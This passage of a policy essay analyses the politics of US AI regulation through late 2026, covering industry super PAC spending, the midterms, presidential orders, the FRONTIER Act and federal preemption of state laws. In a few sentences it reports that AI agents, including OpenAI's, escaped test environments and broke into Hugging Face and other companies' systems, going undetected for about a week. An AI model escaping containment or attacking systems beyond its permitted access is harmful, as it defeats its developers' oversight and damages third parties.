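The founders' own explanation fits the record better than bad drafting does, though neither explains why they left Wiener and Rutinel alone. Someone who objects to any state regulating AI development will object to a careful state law as much as to a careless one, and perhaps more, because the careful law is more likely to last. Andreessen Horowitz made this kind of objection to SB 53. The network's choice of candidates also fits the founders' explanation. It spent between $1 million and $1.5 million on each of four Democrats and one Republican, and many of the people it backed were in safe seats and had little record on AI. One of them, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams,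 says he wants federal guardrails. The network also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

This spending looks like an attempt to win political allies before Congress writes a national law, rather than a response to the costs of existing rules. In August 2025 such rules imposed hardly any costs in the United States, because Colorado had postponed its law and neither California nor New York had yet enacted a frontier safety rule.

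Bad drafting could still have contributed indirectly. The donors feared what states might do next, and SB 1047's first draft and Colorado's law were real examples of what they feared. A company that had read the perjury clause in SB 1047 might reasonably have decided to oppose state AI laws in general instead of negotiating over each one. That would be the kind of spillover the backlash argument requires. But the donors have not said they organised for this reason, and they had large investments to protect in any case.

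### What the November 2026 elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Their majorities were 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it had put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of the group's riskier candidates lost, including Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

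In the general election, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat in Ohio had been the model for the campaign against Bores. Brown won election to the Senate again after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

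In exit polls, two thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The second question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared a biological attack. Neither result is strong evidence about support for frontier safety rules.

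The election results are even weaker evidence about AI. Democrats gained across the country, including in places where no AI committee had spent anything, and Graham might have lost without the industry's help. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost. Still, the elections gave no sign of the popular revulsion against AI regulation that Amodei had predicted, and the visible popular backlash of 2026 was against the industry.

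Companies do not need popular support to block a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. The Democrats will have 56, so even if they all agree on a frontier safety rule, they will need at least four Republicans and the signature of a president who has opposed strict AI rules.

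## How AI safety rules became a party question after 2024

A frontier safety rule will need some Republican votes in the new Senate, so it matters whether Republicans see AI safety as a Democratic cause. California's 2024 dispute over SB 1047 did not follow party lines, since prominent Democrats opposed the bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it. But national Republican leaders were already describing federal AI rules as left-wing, and in January 2025 they took control of the federal government.

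### What a sponsor's party tells a voter

Few voters read bills, but many know which party supports a bill. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarised issues, people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on arguments about the issue.

This can be a reasonable shortcut. Suppose a Republican voter believes that half of all AI bills are good, and that Democrats sponsor 30 per cent of the good ones and 70 per cent of the bad ones. If all she knows about a bill is that a Democrat sponsored it, the probability that it is good falls from 50 per cent to

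(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 30 per cent.

A Republican who distrusts an AI bill because it comes from Democrats has learned nothing about its text, so she distrusts a rule on hiring software and a rule on biological weapons equally. Better drafting would not change her mind unless someone she trusted read the bill and told her about it. A Republican co-sponsor would help, because she could no longer treat the bill as the Democrats' work.

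A Democratic voter may draw the opposite conclusion and like the bill more. A party label therefore hurts a bill most where the other party can block it, as Republicans can in the Senate. It may do little harm in a state that Democrats control, and all three states whose frontier safety rules have come up so far (California, New York and Illinois) have Democratic governors.

### The promise to cancel Biden's order

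President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to Defense One (2024), its main requirement for companies was that developers of "dual-use foundation models" (very capable general-purpose models) share safety test results with the government. Most of the order's other provisions assigned work to federal agencies. By July 2024 this work had produced guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions on matters such as government benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

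Within about two months of the order's signing, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. At a rally in Iowa that December, he said he would do so on his first day in office and also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). His complaint was about censorship, which has little to do with whether a company reports its safety test results to the government.

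In the platform adopted at their convention on 15 July 2024, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They did not explain which ideas they meant. In the order's place, they promised AI development based on free speech and "Human Flourishing".

Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025, when he signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's actions at once. These included the AI order, with its duty to share safety tests, listed between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump gave his reasons for the whole list in two paragraphs about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the economy, without mentioning AI. To put all 78 revocations into effect, he told agencies to end "unlawful and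 radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Three days later, Trump gave reasons that concerned AI in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He named no requirement that had held a company back. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. According to Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025), agencies had already frozen their work under Biden's order, and the new order was a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

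### Vance in Paris and the order on "woke AI"

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest account of the new position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the subject of a summit two years earlier. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he then made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard";
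- excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off;
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship;
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

The second and third points are separate complaints, since a rule can be expensive without being ideological and a chatbot can be biased without any regulation. Vance's examples of bad rules also had little to do with frontier models. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police misinformation, and GDPR for imposing endless legal costs on small firms. He allowed that keeping predators away from children online was different from restricting opinions, but he made no similar distinction between kinds of AI rules.

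Vance's most quoted sentence was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Hodges (2025) noted this qualification with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

This is a clear example of spillover, in which European laws on privacy and online content had become reasons to be suspicious of AI safety in general. Some of this fits Amodei's prediction, since the complaint about GDPR's cost to small firms is about the law's design. But Amodei had expected the backlash to come from companies worn down by pointless AI paperwork, and the people linking these laws to AI safety were national politicians who had other reasons to do so.

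In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", telling federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. His administration was therefore willing to impose rules on AI companies about how their models behaved, and to enforce them through government purchasing, when the rules suited its own side.

The Justice Department later returned to the same theme when it attacked the diversity clause in Colorado's law, as did the administration in its July 2026 proposal against state AI laws. A Republican who had heard only about these disputes could easily conclude that "AI regulation" meant rules about race and speech.

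### Whether a better order would have survived

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the reaction. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the Republican platform an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's overzealous attempt to make AI policy alone, and said the White House should not have tried to make law by decree.

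His criticism of the method has some merit. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months because the next president could revoke it alone, whereas repealing a law would have required Congress. But Congress had shown little sign of passing a law, so the realistic alternative to the order may have been no federal rule at all.

The order was also broad. Time described it as addressing threats to civil rights, privacy and national security while promoting innovation and the use of AI in public services. Biden had therefore put discrimination and dangerous capabilities in one document before Republicans did. If he had signed separate orders on safety testing and discrimination, his opponents would have found it harder to call the safety order a set of left-wing ideas.

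I doubt that a narrow, carefully drafted order on AI testing would have survived, because it would still have been Biden's. Trump's pledge to revoke the actual order came too early to be a response to compliance costs. The order's heaviest duty on private companies was to share test results, which is a light burden for a company that already runs the tests. Trump also revoked Biden's orders on who would run the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments if their leaders could not serve, along with several other lines of succession, so a rule's content had little to do with whether it survived.

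A better design, with a separate order on testing, might have made it easier for Republicans to reissue that order under their own name, because they would not have had to remove the parts on discrimination first.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI before leaving the post, made an economic argument that did not depend on complaints about diversity. He repeatedly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, shutting out start-ups and open-source models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the accusation on his podcast in August 2026. The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences and is known for its long queues. Sacks predicted that any AI regulator would leave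 models waiting for tests and approval, and would handicap the United States against China.

Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported either exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost or applied only to the most advanced models. He said the company tried to make proposals that would slow frontier developers, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage.

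Amodei's argument is stronger on existing laws. SB 53 has no approval process, so it cannot create a queue, and its main duties apply to Anthropic but not to most of the start-ups Sacks was worried about. Sacks's warning applies better to the binding tests that Amodei had been advocating since June. If officials had to clear each new model, staff shortages could delay releases, and a growing company might fear crossing the threshold. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, which weakens the claim that only American companies would face constraints.

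The exchange is relevant to the backlash argument because the two men were arguing about how AI rules should be designed, and the design of the rules Anthropic supported did not settle their dispute. Those rules had the exemptions that critics of overbroad rules usually ask for, but Sacks still treated them as a plan to capture the market. He may have sincerely believed that small duties would grow into large ones, in which case even an excellent first rule would alarm him.

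### Republicans outside the White House

Before Trump took up AI regulation, the parties were moving closer together on it. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials across the country in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, and asked whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
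| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the most likely reason for the change, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others. Officials of both parties expected similar risks and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more willing to legislate about them.

Support also depended on the kind of rule. Of all the officials, 72 per cent favoured regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", while 52 per cent favoured auditing hiring software for bias. The first question combines safety with fairness, so a Republican who wanted only one could not say so. The 20-point difference still suggests a law like Colorado's is harder to agree on than a general commitment to safe AI.

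The second survey ended about six months before Trump's pledge in Iowa, so it records what Republican officials thought before their party's leaders took a position. It cannot show whether the gap grew again afterwards. Local officials are also not typical voters.

NBC's exit poll suggests that worry about AI was not confined to Democrats, even after two years of optimism from the White House. Two thirds of voters in the poll expected AI to do more harm than good. If Republicans cast 45 per cent of the votes and every other voter held that view, then about a quarter of Republicans must have held it too. The real share was probably a good deal higher, since some Democrats and independents surely like AI.

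Some Republicans in Congress also acted independently of their party. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would make frontier developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill had still not had a hearing in mid-September. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought disclosure and outside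 audits could move quickly because both the large developers and safety advocates supported them.

### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

In summer 2026, AI agents left their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, which put pressure on Trump's position. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that fears about AI were a "hoax". He argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reported.

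The next day ten members of the House, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies and noted that OpenAI had not known about its own agents' attack for about a week. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was about to recess until after the midterms. Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home a day early.

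On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories included Greg Brockman and Amodei, who had given money to opposing sides in the election campaign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was among those who attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

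Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. They would monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent outsider would check them again, and a committee of the board would receive the reports. None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took self-policing and optimism to be its main message.

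The three federal approaches since 2023 ask for some of the same things.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political sponsor | A Democratic president | One Republican and one Democrat | A Republican president |
| Main demand on frontier developers | Share safety test results | Publish risk plans and report incidents | Monitor and control their models |
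| Who learns of problems | The government | The public, regulators and outside reviewers | Outside auditors and the company's own board |
| Independent checks | None required | Required | Promised |
| Legal force | Binding until Trump revoked it | Binding if Congress passes it | None |

Trump endorsed more outside auditing than Biden had required or California had kept in SB 53. That makes it hard to believe that Republicans rejected frontier safety rules because of what the rules required of companies. Trump accepted much of their content once it carried his name and nobody could enforce it. The lack of enforcement is still a large concession, because a company that breaks its promise will face only embarrassment. The signatories allowed that lawmakers might one day turn the measures into law, and a Republican who wants to do that can now describe it as finishing Trump's work.

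### A caucus with eight Republicans

On 19 November three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but not pass them. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They plan to endorse existing bipartisan bills, draft new ones and call in developers and experts to brief Congress after serious incidents, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). They mention catastrophic misuse and loss of control over advanced systems, but do not list algorithmic discrimination among their aims.

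Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including Moran, eight of the 29 are Republicans, three of them from Utah. Obernolte and Trahan joined, as did Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047.

Moran said that AI "should not be a partisan issue" and that Congress could have both innovation and safety. His participation gives other Republicans the kind of signal that the voter in the earlier example lacked. Joining a caucus carries very little political risk, however, and a Republican would risk much more by voting against the president's wishes.

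The midterms have also made cooperation less necessary for Democrats. Besides winning Congress, they now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, as Lau and colleagues report. In those states, a Democratic label may even help a safety bill. In Washington, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The Senate could then receive a Democratic bill whose main duties a Republican helped write.

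## How Congress and the White House tried to stop state AI laws

The clause that Trahan has been rewriting would preempt some state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal ban would be the most damaging of the losses that the backlash argument predicts. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislators tried again the next year. A federal ban would remove good laws along with bad ones in all fifty states and stop legislators from passing new ones, and only Congress could lift it early. Such bans can last a long time, as the 1980 bar on a children's advertising rule did.

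### What each version would have removed

How much the states lose depends on whether the wording of the federal law makes it a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. New York can keep its stricter deadline if the federal law is a floor, but has to accept 15 days if it is a ceiling.

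Members of Congress have proposed four main versions since 2025. They would treat the same state laws very differently.

| State law | Moratorium on AI laws (2025) | Ban on laws about model development (June 2026 draft) | Ban on three kinds of duty (FRONTIER Act, July 2026) | Federal minimum (Trahan's revision, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: employers must explain rejections in which AI played a part | Blocked | Kept | Kept | Kept |
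| California: developers must publish summaries of their training data | Blocked | Blocked | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier developers must publish safety plans | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Kept if stricter than the federal duty |
| Several states: chatbots must protect minors | Mostly blocked | Kept if the duty applies after release | Kept | Kept |

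People disagreed about whether the June draft would override state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, as Saxena reported, and the draft's text supports her office's reading. It bars states from keeping in effect any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and it counts a developer's pre-release safety evaluations as development.

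### A moratorium, a defence bill and an executive order

The earliest and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's large tax and spending bill. It would have covered laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions such as general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It would not have given companies any federal safety duties in return. Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

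That vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once he was certain to lose. He had tried to compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians, but she backed out. Still, Republicans helped defeat the moratorium in a Congress they controlled.

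Supporters then turned to the defence bill, which often carries unrelated proposals because Congress passes one every year. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The attempt to use the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

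On 11 December 2025 Trump acted alone by signing Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he threatened the states instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the two main threats. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The second threat covered only funds that states did not need for building networks.

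In March 2026 the White House then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

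Trump's order has had little legal effect so far. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money. That leaves out Colorado, where the Justice Department had joined xAI's existing lawsuit in April.

### Federal safety duties in exchange for state powers

The moratorium's failure suggested that a bare ban could not pass, and on 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered a trade. Their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to:

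- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it;
- report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months;
- pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The duties resembled those in SB 53, but California requires no audits and its fines do not increase daily. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years, so neither side could count on keeping what it gained from the deal.

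Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups opposed it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Ted Lieu, one of the co-chairs, had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

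Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the publication of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

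The narrower ban had no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, complained in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising the three-year limit in the June draft, although Keith attributes that limit to the FRONTIER Act. A permanent ban would presumably worry him more.

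The bill's federal duties were stronger than anything the states had enacted. They depended on a developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit |
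| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate |

Counting money spent on AI improves on SB 53, which would put only its lighter duties on a young company that had little revenue but had raised billions to train models. The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. California had given up audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models, among other provisions, after the fight over SB 1047, and a Republican whom Trump has endorsed several times was now sponsoring versions of both.

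The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal yet. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The backlash argument gave no reason to expect that the people who most wanted to stop the states would offer federal safety duties in exchange. They may have done so because they needed Democratic votes, as Jung argues, and because state laws had given Democrats something to trade. News of rogue AI agents cannot explain the original offer, because the draft came out a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Even a clumsy state law can help in this kind of bargaining, since companies may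 concede more to escape a burdensome law than a mild one. But the offer was only a bill, and Congress could have left the country with less protection by keeping the ban on state laws and weakening the federal duties.

The FRONTIER Act also had a gap that its supporters seldom mentioned. Its federal duties applied only to developers that used more than 10^26 operations, but its ban on state laws protected anyone who built an AI model. Officials could raise that threshold, but only Congress could lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the developer would owe no federal safety plan, and no state could require one.

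Trahan's revision would close most of this gap. On 19 November she released a summary that replaces the ban with what she calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and this will not always be obvious. For example, a state law that requires reports within 72 hours but covers fewer kinds of incident is stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

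### Which state laws supporters blamed

The best direct evidence that a faulty law contributed to the federal reaction is that supporters of preemption named Colorado's. In the December order, Trump used its ban on algorithmic discrimination as his example of a harmful state law and claimed that the ban might force AI models to give false answers. The FTC's July proposal used the same law. But Trump's main objection was ideological, and he could have made it against a version of the law with less paperwork and the same ban.

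More often, supporters complained about the number of state laws and bills rather than their quality. During the fight over the moratorium, they pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, a complaint they could have made even if every bill had been well drafted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, later counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025. Of these, 131 became law, so only about one in nine imposed any duties.

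The bills in Congress give even less support to the claim that bad drafting was the cause. In the June draft's findings, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that model development needs uniform federal oversight because it matters to the national economy and international competition, and they criticised no state law. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act also listed avoiding a patchwork of state rules as a purpose, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office described the frontier laws that the bill would displace as "closely related" to the federal bill and did not call them badly designed. SB 1047 was not among the reasons given in the order, the draft or the FRONTIER Act.

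Supporters of the June draft and the FRONTIER Act blamed Colorado's law, but both bills would have left its rules for employers in place and displaced the much narrower frontier laws. Colorado's reputation may still have made preemption in general sound more reasonable, which could be called spillover. But Congress often displaces state laws when it regulates the same subject itself, and companies would have wanted a single frontier rule even if Colorado had never passed its law.

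### The case for one national rule

The argument for preemption is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for California and another for Texas. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. The worst harms would also cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with such catastrophic risks.

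National security is a related reason. A state cannot order a developer in another state to suspend a dangerous model nationwide, but the FRONTIER Act would have given the Secretary of Commerce that power. Supporters also worry that state rules will slow American companies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported both bills, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

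According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said that some online safety laws impose conflicting duties by requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also expects states to define AI products differently, and thinks small businesses might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, because companies care about having a consistent national standard.

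His example of conflicting duties is good, but it does little to support the FRONTIER Act, which would have let states keep their own AI rules on age verification. The frontier laws that the Act would have displaced differ less. A developer can meet both California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Small businesses would also gain little from the Act, because the frontier laws mostly exempt them.

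CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that companies would adopt AI faster. No independent estimate supports the figure. If preemption had no effect on adoption, the saving would fall to about $39 billion.

### The case for leaving states free to act

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency. He thinks Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it, and courts could settle any direct contradictions under the rule that federal law prevails. This would address much of the complaint about patchworks without banning state laws. It would also put the burden on Congress to pass a good law and give companies that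 want preemption a reason to support it.

Fiefia argues that states can try different approaches and Congress can copy the ones that work. The June draft already borrowed from the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had less to copy.

The 203 state legislators who signed a letter against the June draft, including Fiefia, also worried about lawsuits. They wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the ban in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, a developer could argue that the law really regulates development, because the developer can comply only by changing how it trains the model. The state might well win, since the draft protected laws on what happens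 after release, but it would have to pay for the case and might be unable to enforce the law until the case ended.

Many opponents doubted that Congress would keep a federal law up to date. Brad Carson, who helps to lead the Public First network, said that state legislators had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and called restricting them "a generational mistake". His warning applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's permanent ban than to the three-year ban he was discussing. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project overstated the case when she said that the June draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return", since audits every six months and federal whistleblower protection were real concessions.

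The public seems to want more AI regulation, whichever level of government provides it. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That makes a ban on state laws hard to defend to voters if it comes without federal duties. The survey is much weaker evidence about whether voters would accept a ban that included them.

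### What the threat had changed by December 2026

By early December 2026, none of these attempts had displaced a state AI law. In August 2025, a federal judge did rule in Kohls v. Bonta that federal law preempted a California law on AI election deepfakes, but the federal law was Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Colorado had replaced its Act while the xAI lawsuit was pending, but its legislators had been trying to rewrite it since before Trump's order. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it first. If it expires, Trahan will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control, where a ban on stricter state laws has much less chance of passing.

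States kept legislating despite the threat. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Los Angeles Times that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it would fragment the rules. He signed it, although he had helped stop an earlier bill two years before. Many state bills did become narrower, which the Los Angeles Times attributes mainly to governors who had vetoed or blocked broader ones. Governors had begun doing this well before Trump's order.

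Utah is the clearest exception. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

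HB 286 was neither broad nor poorly targeted, and it came from the president's own party, so poor design probably doesn't explain the White House's hostility. The letter probably worked because Utah's Republican senators did not want to defy Trump. The same pressure would have had little effect on the Democrats in Illinois, who enacted a stricter law that July. Sponsoring the bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons. He plans to introduce the bill again in 2027.

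## Whether waiting would have left later safety rules better off

If Fiefia's bill passes in 2027, its supporters will say that Utah lost a year of protection, and its critics may say that the delay produced a better law. Neither side could prove its claim, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Utah had passed the bill in 2026. The backlash argument has the same problem everywhere, because it compares the rules that follow a poor early rule with the rules that would have come without it, and only one of these outcomes can be observed in any place.

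Colorado and Connecticut offer the closest available comparison between acting early and waiting. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, while Connecticut let a similar bill die in 2024 and enacted a broad AI law in 2026. Connecticut avoided the postponements and lawsuit that Colorado faced, which favours waiting. But Colorado still ended up with a law, whereas the backlash argument implies that its false start would have left it without one.

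Even comparing Colorado with Connecticut is a poor test of waiting, because Connecticut's legislators could watch Colorado and learn from its mistakes. If every state waited, none would have another state's mistakes to learn from.

### The laws that hardly anyone fought

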